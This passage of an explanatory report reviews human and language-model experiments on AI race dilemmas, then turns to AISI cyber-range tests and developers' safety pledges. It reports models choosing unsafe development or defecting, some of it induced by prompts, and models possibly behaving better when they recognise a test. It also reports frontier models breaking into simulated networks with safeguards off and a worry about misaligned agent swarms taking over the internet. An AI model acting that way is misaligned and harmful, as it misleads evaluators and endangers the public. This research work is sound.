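For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paid pairs of strangers to play an AI race online. The game is based on Han's earlier model of safe and unsafe teams. (Language models have played it too, as the next section describes.)

Two players each run a company. In every round, each player chooses either Safe development, which moves their company forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moves it 1.5 steps. The race has a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The company that has gone furthest wins 100 points, worth £2, and a tie splits the prize.

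A player who wins or ties may then suffer a setback and lose everything they earned in the race. The chance of a setback is proportional to the share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe. For a player who chose Unsafe in every round, it is 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

In each round, the two companies also divide 4 points in proportion to their speed, and a company that chooses Safe pays 1 point for its precautions. The payoffs are therefore T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6. T − R and P − S are both 1.4, so Unsafe is the dominant choice. Two Unsafe companies divide the same 4 points as two Safe ones but don't pay for precautions, so P is also greater than R, which makes each round on its own a deadlock.

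The risk of a setback can change this over a whole race. Two players who always make the same choice will tie and split the prize. If both always choose Safe, each can expect 50 points from the prize plus 9 from nine rounds at 1 point, or 59 points. If both always choose Unsafe, each would get 50 + 18 = 68 points without a setback. With a maximum risk of m, each can expect 68(1 − m) points, which is less than 59 when m is above about 13%. Above that level, both players would do better if they both chose Safe, and the race becomes a social dilemma.

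The table shows the expected payoffs for players who make the same choice in every round.

| Maximum risk | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock |
| 30% (not tested) | 85.1 | 59 | 47.6 | 5.4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Stag hunt |
| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Stag hunt |

For such players the race is a prisoner's dilemma only when the maximum risk is between about 13% and 51%, and the experiment didn't include a version in that range.

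Real players can change their minds during a race, so a player who always chooses Safe is easy to exploit. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, a rival can beat such a player by half a step by choosing Unsafe once. The rival takes a 10% risk of a setback but can expect about 99 points instead of 59. Fernández Domingos and Han compared four simple strategies and found that always choosing Safe was never an equilibrium. At a maximum risk of 90%, the only equilibrium was for both players to start with Safe and then copy each other's last move.

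### What the players did

Of the 471 people who signed up, 340 finished. The main analysis covers the 2,888 decisions that 338 players made after the first round.

On average, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han recorded a prediction that people would choose Unsafe less often at 90% than at 60%, but the results didn't support it. They added the 10% version later. The difference of about eight points between that version and each of the others is only just statistically significant (p = 0.049, where p is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if there were none).

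Even that result is doubtful. The test treats all players as independent, although the two members of each pair were reacting to each other. A regression that accounts for this finds no reliable difference. The groups also differed in other ways. South Africans made up 69% of the players in the 10% version but only 23% in the 60% version.

People responded to the risk much more weakly than the theory predicts. As the maximum risk rises from 10% to 90%, the expected payoff from mutual unsafe play falls from 61 points to 7, yet people chose Unsafe only slightly less often. They also chose Safe more than a third of the time at 10%, where the race is a deadlock and a selfish player has little reason to choose it.

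The rival's last move seemed to matter more. For a player who had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.3 to 2.8. An even chance of choosing Unsafe would rise to about 65%. But some pairs may have been more reckless than others throughout, which would look like players copying their rivals. In a second model that allows for such differences between pairs, the odds were about 1.3 times as high, and the effect was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057).

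The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind was associated with about 34% higher odds of choosing Unsafe in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and 27% higher odds in another (p = 0.113). The two versions differ only in whether they account for a player's choice in the first round. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose it again. A simpler analysis that averages over these situations doesn't find that players who were behind took more risks.

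Fernández Domingos and Han present all these findings about rivals and race position as exploratory and warn against reading them as causal. Several models predict that a trailing developer will take more risks, including Armstrong and colleagues' model when each team knows its own capability. An experiment that randomly gave one player a head start would test this much better.

The two researchers also fitted an evolutionary model to the data. When players in the model respond strongly to payoffs, unsafe conduct almost disappears once the maximum risk is above about 60%. The model matches what people did only if its players hardly respond to payoffs, so it reproduces the results mostly by adding noise. At the best-fitting setting, a player has a 52% chance of copying someone who is 10 points better off, compared with 50% if the choice were random.

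### Payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma

There is much more evidence from the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) combined data from 15 papers, in which 2,415 people made 157,170 choices. In most of these experiments, a computer randomly ended or continued the game after each round, and the players knew the probability that it would continue. This probability works like a discount factor. People played several games in a row with different partners, so they could learn from experience.

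To compare experiments, Dal Bó and Fréchette divided the temptation gap and the fear gap by R − P, the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection. Both ratios are 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma this reference uses, with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. Here are their estimates of how many people would cooperate in the first round of such a game.

| Chance of another round | 10.5% | 50% | 89.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
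| First game a person plays | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| Seventh game | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| Fifteenth game | 20% | 50% | 81% |

Beginners barely respond to the chance of another round. Players who have had fourteen practice games behave more as the theory predicts, and most defect when the chance is well below the minimum of one third calculated earlier. This may matter for AI, because a government or company deciding whether to race for superintelligence won't have had that practice.

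People often defect even when cooperation could last. By the seventh game, 49% of people cooperated in experiments where cooperation could be an equilibrium, compared with 14% where it couldn't. Much of the remaining variation depends on the fear gap, which isn't part of the condition for cooperation to last. In one experiment with payoffs equivalent to T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = −15, very few people cooperated, even though the chance of another round was 75% and cooperation could last at any chance above 50%.

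As in any stag hunt, players also need confidence in each other. With those payoffs, cooperating until the other player defects is better than always defecting only if a player is at least 80% confident that the other will cooperate too. This supports Jervis's view that the harm from being exploited is a major reason cooperation fails. But Dal Bó and Fréchette also found low cooperation in some games where the required confidence was below 50%, so confidence isn't the whole explanation either.

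The next table uses their estimates to compare the three kinds of leverage. It starts from the same prisoner's dilemma, with a 50% chance of another round, and gives the predicted cooperation in a person's seventh game. The calculation is new, and nobody has run this comparison as an experiment.

| What each defector adds | T | R | P | S | Predicted cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 49% |
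| Half a point of private gain | 4.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 | 38% |
| Half a point of external harm | 4 | 3 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 52% |
| Half a point of shared harm | 3.5 | 3 | 0 | −0.5 | 57% |

This matches the earlier calculations for repeated games, including the small benefit from external harm.

Multiplying all the payoffs by the same number made no significant difference in the combined data. That fits the earlier argument that leverage changes the best choice only if some kinds of leverage grow faster than others. However, the sums in these experiments were all small.

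### When people play only once

Many people cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma that they play only once, and how many do so depends on the payoffs.

Researchers disagree about which payoffs matter for cooperation. Mengel (2018), in *Risk and Temptation*, analysed 96 studies with more than 3,500 participants and found that differences in cooperation between games played once were best explained by the risk of cooperating when the other player defects. Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner’s Dilemma*, reanalysed her data. Of the 73 games that people had played once or with changing partners, only 36 were prisoner's dilemmas in which mutual cooperation also gave the highest combined payoff. In those 36, neither risk nor temptation had a significant effect, though a real effect could easily go undetected in so few games.

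Gächter and colleagues then ran their own experiments with eight games. R was always 500, T was 600 or 800, P was 200 or 400, and S varied from 20 to 180. In the largest experiment, 1,609 people each played one game. On average, about 59% cooperated in the four games where mutual cooperation brought a large gain over mutual defection, and about 52% in the four where the gain was small. Temptation made no clear difference in that experiment, but it reduced cooperation in another, in which each person saw all eight games and could compare them.

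These results don't refute the idea of a dominant strategy, because the experimenters controlled only the money, and players also care about other things. Someone who would feel bad about exploiting a cooperative stranger may not be in a prisoner's dilemma. It is therefore risky to infer which game is being played from the financial payoffs alone, whether the players are students or AI companies.

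Two of the eight games come close to testing the effect of external harm. Both have a T of 600 and an R of 500, but P and S are 400 and 180 in the first and 200 and 20 in the second. A player gains almost the same amount by defecting in either game, so the main difference is that defection hurts the other player more in the second. Cooperation was higher in the second game in all three samples, at 64% compared with 47% in the largest. But in the matching pair of games with a T of 800, cooperation was higher in the more harmful game only among students. People may therefore respond to external harm even when they play once, although in the model it has no effect on a selfish player in that case. This evidence is too mixed to rely on.

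### Paying to avert a disaster

In a *collective-risk* game, everyone loses if the group contributes too little. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes the original version by Milinski and colleagues. Each person in a group of six started with €40 and could give €0, €2 or €4 in each of ten rounds. If the group collected €120, everyone kept what they hadn't given. Otherwise, they lost it all with a probability of 10%, 50% or 90%.

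If everyone gives a fair share of €20, each player keeps the other €20. If nobody gives anything, each can expect €36 when the risk is 10%, €20 when it is 50% and €4 when it is 90%. Only the highest risk gives a selfish group a clear reason to meet the target. Even then, it is also an equilibrium for everyone to give nothing, because no player can raise €120 alone. The game resembles a stag hunt, except that a player who expects the others to cover the whole target does best to give nothing.

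Higher risk increased contributions, but only about half the groups succeeded even when the risk was 90%. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* notes that most groups in the experiment missed the target by a small margin. This is the worst outcome, since the players contribute most of what is needed to prevent the disaster and still face the full risk.

Barrett and Dannenberg found in the poker-chip experiment described earlier that uncertainty about the target can make failure almost certain. Each of the ten players could buy ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1. Every chip bought paid each player €0.05, and if the group bought fewer than the target, everyone lost €15.

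We can estimate how much uncertainty a selfish player can tolerate by comparing the cost of one more chip with its benefit. A €1 chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return. If the target is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of 20 chips, one more chip reduces the chance of disaster by a twentieth, which is worth €0.75 to the buyer. If the range is only 10 chips, it is worth €1.50. Selfish players should therefore stop buying when the target is between 140 and 160, but keep buying when it is between 145 and 155. The results fit this prediction. Every group failed with the wider range, but Hurlstone and colleagues report that 40% succeeded with the narrower one.

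In Hurlstone and colleagues' own experiment, people gave much more than this kind of reasoning predicts. The table compares the total selfish players would give in equilibrium, the best total for the group and the average total that groups gave. The last column shows how many of the ten groups in each condition gave at least $120.

| Target | Selfish players | Best for the group | Actual average | Reached $120 |
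|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be $120 | $120 | $120 | $119 | 9 |
| Between $0 and $240 | $11 | $107 | $101 | 3 |
| Narrowed halfway to $84–$156 | $99 | $156 | $109 | 4 |
| Narrowed halfway to $108–$132 | $125 | $132 | $124 | 7 |

With the widest range, one more dollar reduces the chance of disaster by only 1/240, so selfish players should give almost nothing. Real groups gave about nine times as much as predicted, possibly because players saw each other's contributions after every round and could reciprocate. Barrett and Dannenberg's players contributed only once. Contributions under wide uncertainty fell as the game went on, though.

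Despite this generosity, significantly fewer groups reached $120 when the target was uncertain than when it was known (p = 0.02). The improvement from three groups to seven after the most precise warning could be due to chance (p = 0.18).

Talking may also have helped. With a known target, nine of the ten groups in this experiment succeeded, compared with about half of Milinski and colleagues' groups at the 90% risk. The sums and the target were almost the same, but Hurlstone and colleagues' players twice made proposals and pledges. The experiments also differed in other ways. For example, failure in Hurlstone and colleagues' experiment meant losing 90% of the money for certain. According to Hurlstone and colleagues, earlier studies found that people mostly keep their pledges when they know the target, but give less than they pledged when they don't.

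### What these games leave untested

Players in the AI race game could earn at most £5 on top of their fixed fee. Gächter and colleagues cite studies of similar games in which higher stakes made little difference, but those stakes were still sums that a researcher could afford. No experimenter can threaten people with losing their company or their lives, so the experiments can't show how people behave when S is disastrous, or when a disaster is very unlikely but would far outweigh any possible gain.

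The players were also anonymous strangers. In the race game they couldn't talk, make promises or build a reputation that would outlast the game, and all three could make real developers more cooperative. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* describes a game in which communication improved results, though it had no effect on committed free riders. But unlike a student who gives up £1 to be fair, executives and officials answer to shareholders or voters, who may punish them for restraint.

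Most of these games take less than an hour, but *Co-evolution of behaviour and beliefs in social dilemmas* describes collective-risk experiments in Spain that ran for 28 days, with one round a day. This gives habits and norms more time to form, although 28 days is still short compared with a race between companies or countries.

Players also knew the rules far better than any developer does. In the race game, each player's screen showed both companies' progress and accumulated risk, and players had to pass a test on the rules before starting. Even the players with an uncertain disaster threshold knew the exact range it would be drawn from. Real developers disagree about how likely a disaster is, whether safety work reduces it and how far ahead their rivals are. The experiments can't show whether such disagreements would make people more careful or give them an excuse to race.

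The race game's biggest gap on the question of leverage is that a setback hurts only the player who took the risk, so the game doesn't test external or shared harm. Researchers could easily change this by making one player's setback wipe out both players' earnings. A player who fell behind could then be hurt by the winner's mistakes.

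## Experiments with language models

Companies are starting to let language models negotiate contracts, buy supplies and settle disputes for them, and governments might use these models for strategic advice. If AI agents will be among the players, it matters how they respond when defection has a higher payoff than cooperation.

### The AI race with two companies

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in the AI race that Fernández Domingos and Han had run with people. Both researchers also worked on the new study. Each model played 30 two-company races against a copy of itself. The table shows how often five of the models chose Unsafe at each maximum risk of a setback.

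| Model | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

People chose Unsafe 64%, 56% and 56% of the time. OpenAI's two small models didn't become safer as the risk rose from 10% to 90%, while Google's three did.

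The other two models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, which chose Unsafe in 22% of the first five rounds, and Claude Opus 5, which did so in 33%. Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at a risk of 10% and almost never at 90%. If it played each risk level equally often, its 33% average implies that it almost never chose Unsafe at 60% either. For players who make the same choice all race, the game is a deadlock at 10% and a stag hunt at 60% and 90%, so Opus 5 seems to have stopped choosing Unsafe between the same two risk levels where the game changes type. Fernández Domingos and Han's evolutionary model predicts Unsafe play 99% of the time at a risk of 10%, 98% at 60% and 2% at 90%. The switch comes later in their model because opening with Unsafe and then copying the rival does well at 60%.

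The "extreme policies" in the paper's subtitle are patterns of play that a model repeats with little variation. Pham and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to group the first five rounds of 760 players' races and found eleven common patterns. All eleven occurred among the 340 people. All 60 of Opus 5's records fell into two of them, and 95% of GPT-5 nano's fell into three. GPT-5.4 nano was the exception, with about half of its records fitting no pattern. Its average of 54% was still very close to the human 56%, so a matching average is little evidence that a model plays as people do.

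People were unsurprisingly more varied, since the human sample contains 340 different players, whereas 60 runs of one model are more like one player playing 60 times. But the uniformity could matter in practice, because if several AI companies took advice from the same model, they might all race or all hold back. Analyses that treat each actor's choice as independent would not account for this correlation.

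### Races with more companies

GPT-5 nano and GPT-5.4 nano also played races with three, four and five companies. Adding companies changes the payoffs because more companies share each round's points, and the prize if they tie, while each company still loses as many points by taking precautions. The next table shows the expected payoffs at a maximum risk of 60%, again for companies that make the same choice in every round. T is now the payoff from being the only Unsafe company, and S is the payoff from being the only Safe one.

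| Companies | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Stag hunt |
| 3 | 46.2 | 36.3 | 18.1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 4 | 44.8 | 25 | 13.6 | −2.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 5 | 43.9 | 18.2 | 10.9 | −3.9 | Prisoner's dilemma |

At a 60% risk, a third company makes Unsafe the dominant choice. At 90%, the race remains a stag hunt with up to five companies. These calculations are new and don't come from the paper. A model that followed the payoffs should therefore choose Unsafe more often at 60% when a third company joins, but would have little reason to do so at 90%.

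Neither model did this. GPT-5.4 nano's rate of Unsafe choices rose from 50% to 84% at a risk of 60%, but also from 57% to 82% at a risk of 90%. GPT-5 nano's rate hardly changed with a third company, rose to about 30% at both risk levels with four, and then fell with five. Pham and colleagues warn against attributing these figures to group size alone. They ran only ten races for each combination, the prompts get longer as companies join, and they had no matching set of two-company races.

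### What a change of prompt can do

A single instruction often had more effect than the payoffs. Pham and colleagues added a description of the company's executive to the prompt, at six levels from very cautious to very fond of risk. Changing the description from the most cautious to the most fond of risk raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The increase was 98 points for GPT-5.4 nano, whose rate differed by only 8 points across the three levels of actual risk. A company might therefore be able to make its agent race just by instructing it to.

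The models may also have misunderstood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this by asking 685 questions of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that wasn't one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and expected payoffs only 17% of the time. When the researchers gave it the arithmetic for the current round, it chose Unsafe 61% of the time, up from 52%, although the confidence intervals overlap. The larger models may well do better, but their choices alone don't show whether they understood the game.

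### Safety dilemmas told as stories

The race is one game with one story, while *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,535 short scenarios built on six games. The scenarios started from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of ways AI could cause harm. GPT-5.1 picked out 604 risks that depend on how several parties act and matched each with the games that could describe it. It then wrote a story for each match, without terms from game theory, and filtered out the weaker stories. Two people who read 30 of the stories without seeing the payoffs agreed on the game in 26 of them.

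In one of the benchmark's prisoner's dilemmas, the defence ministers of two rival states each decide whether to accept verifiable limits on autonomous strike drones or deploy them quickly. Claude Opus 4.5 recommended the limits, while xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast recommended deployment. This scenario is about as close as the benchmark comes to an international crisis, but it lasts only one move, so neither side can escalate, back down or misread the other's response.

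Each of 15 models chose separately for both players. The table shows how often the two choices gave the highest combined payoff. The last column shows the average change for 14 of the models when they saw only a table of payoffs, with no story.

| Game | Scenarios | With the story | Change with payoffs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 490 | 47% | −47 points |
| Chicken | 379 | 77% | +2 points |
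| Stag hunt | 317 | 57% | −11 points |
| Battle of the sexes | 141 | 47% | −23 points |
| Coordination | 180 | 80% | +18 points |
| No conflict | 28 | 100% | −7 points |

(In the coordination game, the players only need to make the same choice. In battle of the sexes, they also want to match, but each prefers a different option.)

The models chose the best joint outcome in 61% of all scenarios, but they differed widely. In the prisoner's dilemma, Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated with a copy of itself 98% of the time, GPT-5.2 did so 59% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2%. Cooperative models did much worse when Cobben and colleagues paired their answers with those of other models. For Opus 4.5, mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell by 44 percentage points.

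With the stories, five of the 15 models reached mutual cooperation less often in the stag hunt than in the prisoner's dilemma, even though a player has more reason to cooperate in a stag hunt. Opus 4.5's rate was 98% in the prisoner's dilemma and 70% in the stag hunt, and GPT-5.2's was 59% and 31%. One possible reason is that GPT-5.1's instructions for writing stag hunts described cooperation as the risky option, which a cautious model might avoid whatever the payoffs.

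Without the stories, Opus 4.5 played as textbook game theory predicts. It never achieved mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma but achieved it 90% of the time in the stag hunt. Among the 14 models tested both ways, mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from about 50% with the stories to 3% without them.

Part of this drop makes sense, because the stories mention patients, voters and civilians who would suffer if both players defected, and the payoff tables leave them out. A model that takes their suffering into account isn't playing the game in the table. But this can't explain the whole drop. When Cobben and colleagues kept the stories and only added the payoff numbers, the rate of best outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken still fell by 11 points on average. It fell by 15 to 30 points for several models, including the GPT-5 family, and hardly at all for Claude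 Sonnet 4.5.

### Messages, contracts and mediators

Cobben and colleagues also tested whether institutions would help, by adding a few sentences to each story for six of the models. A trusted mediator who privately recommended an action to each player helped most, raising the rate of best outcomes from 62% to 93%. But the mediator always recommended the action that was best for the group, so the result may show only that models take advice.

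Telling each player that the other had signed a binding contract to cooperate helped by only 3 points overall, and it raised crashes in chicken from 6% to 38%. A non-binding message had a similar effect. A driver who knows that the other will swerve does best to keep going, and both drivers received this assurance. An unconditional commitment like this contract also gives a selfish player no reason to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. The experiment did not include a conditional contract.

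### The same models in different experiments

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games and collected 826,990 decisions. The cooperation rate in games such as the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

GPT-5 nano was therefore the least cooperative of 25 models in one experiment and the safest of seven in another. Gemini 3 Flash showed the reverse pattern.

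| Model | Cooperation in Affonso's games | Both cooperate in Cobben and colleagues' prisoner's dilemmas | Safe choices in the first five rounds of the AI race |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 1.5% | 49% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57% | 18% | 27% |

The columns measure different things, and Unsafe is sometimes the better choice in the race. But GPT-5 nano chose Safe 88% of the time even at a risk of 10%, where both companies would earn more by racing. Affonso gave the options neutral names such as J and F, while in the race they were named Safe and Unsafe. The names may have affected this model's choices more than the payoffs did.

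Results also go out of date quickly. In Affonso's data, cooperation fell from 50% for GPT-4o mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 nano, and rose from 8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for Gemini 3 Flash. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time. When Cobben and colleagues wanted to repeat some of their tests, the providers had withdrawn two of the 15 models.

Whether a model defects probably depends more on what it is trying to achieve than on how well it reasons, though a good reasoner with selfish aims will find the dominant strategy. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) supports the idea that models defect more as they get better at reasoning. In its public goods game, models could contribute to a common pot and choose to join an institution that punished free-riders. Some models joined almost unanimously and kept contributing, but reasoning models tended to free-ride, and cooperation tended to fail when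 models reasoned about how to maximise their own payoffs. But Affonso found that which company made a model was a better predictor of its cooperation than its reasoning ability was. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time, and its "Thinking" version 26.5%. Opus 4.5 reasoned before answering in Cobben and colleagues' stories and still cooperated almost every time.

The clearest response to incentives in these experiments came in the last round of Affonso's ten-round games. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine but never in round ten, when the other player could no longer retaliate. The wording and payoffs were the same in both rounds. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 still cooperated about 57% of the time in round ten, compared with 10% to 20% for people in similar experiments.

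### Telling leverage from labels

*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models play differently when every payoff is multiplied by the same number, which leaves the best choice unchanged. Five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.20, played 10,000 ten-round prisoner's dilemmas in five languages. The penalties were between 0 and 10 in the basic version, and the researchers multiplied them by numbers from 0.01 to 1,000.

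Cooperation changed substantially with the scale of the penalties, often in opposite directions for different models. Han and colleagues point out that the theory predicts no change only if the penalties are all that a player cares about. A model with a fixed reluctance to betray its partner could reasonably defect more as the penalties grew. But that wouldn't explain their strangest result, that when no penalty was above 1, all five models cooperated more when told to be selfish than when told to be cooperative. The comparison between languages is less reliable, because the Arabic and Chinese prompts listed penalties and then asked the player to maximise a reward.

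*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) had a more reassuring result. Before playing a prisoner's dilemma, each model was given a percentage for how similar the other player was to it. Multiplying the payoffs by 3 or 10 made no qualitative difference. But when cooperation brought larger benefits, the Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma models cooperated nearly all the time once the similarity reached a threshold somewhere between 10% and 30%, while the GPT model's behaviour didn't change.

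This would make sense for a player who treats its own choice as evidence about what a similar player will do. If the other makes the same choice with probability p, such a player expects to do better by cooperating when

p > (T − S) / [(T − S) + (R − P)].

With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, p has to be above two thirds for cooperation to have the higher expected payoff. A larger gain from mutual cooperation lowers this threshold, while multiplying all the payoffs by the same number leaves it unchanged. A player who takes the other's choice as fixed would defect however similar the two players are.

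A better test of leverage would change one kind of payoff at a time and keep the wording the same. The earlier example, in which AI added 3 points of private gain, external harm or shared harm to a prisoner's dilemma, would work well in a single round. The table shows what a selfish player should do and what a player seeking the highest combined payoff should do.

| What each defector adds | Selfish player | Player who maximises the combined payoff |
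|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Defects | Cooperates |
| 3 points of private gain | Defects | Defects |
| 3 points of external harm | Defects | Cooperates |
| 3 points of shared harm | Cooperates | Cooperates |

Both players defect when the extra leverage is private gain and cooperate when it is shared harm. A model that made the same choice in both cases would be following a habit or a label. If it switched, it would be responding to leverage, and its choices in the other two rows would show whose payoffs affected its decisions. None of the experiments above made this comparison.

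The switch would also have to persist with new names for the options, a different story and larger units. Researchers would need to check that the model could calculate the payoffs. They would also need to choose numbers that don't appear in textbooks, because GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash can name the game in more than 95% of Cobben and colleagues' scenarios. Models might also behave better when they recognise a test. Cobben and colleagues found only nine signs of this in 2,666 records of the models' reasoning, but half of the ten models they checked provided only summaries, and a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

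Real stakes are harder to create, because a model loses nothing when its imaginary company fails. Whoever deploys the model bears the gains and losses, and also writes its instructions. An experiment closer to the real problem would therefore pay people according to the results, let them instruct the agents that play for them, and test whether they ask for more ruthless agents as the reward for defecting rises.

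## What developers and governments have done

By December 2026, testers had measured some of what AI could help one actor do, and the leading developers had made enough public choices to compare their behavior with the game-theoretic models. But a high test score doesn't show how much an ordinary attacker gains, and a developer may slow down for reasons unrelated to its rivals.

### What AI can do in a test

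The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, builds simulated computer networks for the models to attack. One network, The Last Ones, represents a small company with weak defences, and an attacker needs 32 steps to take it over. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to do so. By May 2026 it was succeeding in six of ten attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

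AISI later built a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberate way in. The models started with a network connection but no login, and had to obtain an administrator's scrambled password. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two OpenAI models broke in on every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took about 15 hours and cost $168, compared with 43 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

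The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI considers this a conservative estimate of the models' abilities. But nobody was defending the network, AISI had turned off one of Windows' protections, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. It also thinks many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

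The trend is steep even without this result. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, or about 5.9-fold a year. Two newer models then exceeded both trends, though AISI couldn't tell whether they marked the start of a faster trend.

### What an ordinary attacker gains

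AISI ran the Zero Energy test with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, which an ordinary customer can't do. That barrier may not last, because anyone can download and modify *open-weight* models. AISI estimates that these trail the best closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

AISI also didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker. The Jakarta Post mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, but we don't know what those attackers could have done without AI.

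A randomised trial can answer that kind of question, and Hong and co-authors (February 2026) ran one in biology. They gave some novices in a laboratory access to AI models from mid-2025. On the trial's main measure, 5.2% of those with access succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those without, and the difference was not statistically significant.

AISI had earlier found that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as those with only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. The two results are compatible if the hard part is doing the work by hand. In Sotos's formula, only people who can do that work count towards N.

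But the trial doesn't rule out a moderate benefit, because so few people succeeded in either group. A trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting even a doubling of the 6.6% success rate. Newer models may also help more than those from mid-2025.

Defenders benefit from AI too. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. OpenAI's agents found a dangerous flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not yet released a new version. Finding flaws faster helps defenders only if the fixes reach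 users.

In terms of the n-actor model, AI has probably raised both the private gain (b) from some attacks, by making them cheaper, and the external harm (h) that a well-equipped attacker can do. There is much less evidence that it has enabled many more people to cause mass destruction.

Nobody has measured the shared harm (c) that might restrain developers, but some developers have said what they fear. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the internet, causing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic would be harmed along with everyone else.

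### What a choice could reveal

If payoffs alone explained what a developer did, its choices would reveal the order of those payoffs.

| What the developer does | What this implies | Games it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Races while its rivals race | P > S | Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt, deadlock |
| Slows down while its rivals race | S > P | Chicken, cooperation dominant |
| Races while its rivals hold back | T > R | Prisoner's dilemma, chicken, deadlock |
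| Holds back while its rivals do too | R > T | Stag hunt, cooperation dominant |
| Seeks an enforceable limit on everyone | R > P | All except deadlock |

Only the situations in the third and fourth rows can distinguish a prisoner's dilemma from a stag hunt. No developer has clearly been in either situation, because the leading companies have never all held back at once in a way the others could verify.

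### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company had dropped this promise and would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

This fits the first row of the table. Anthropic didn't want to be the only company to stop, as we would expect in a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or a deadlock. The exception for a large lead also resembles Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a leader can take more precautions when it is further ahead. But investors may also have mattered. A promise that could halt a company's main business is a risk to them, and Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock market listing about three months later.

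The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* described the same pressure. Their request for government help rules out a deadlock for them but not for their employers. They also gave up little by signing, and signing could protect their reputations if something went wrong.

### Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

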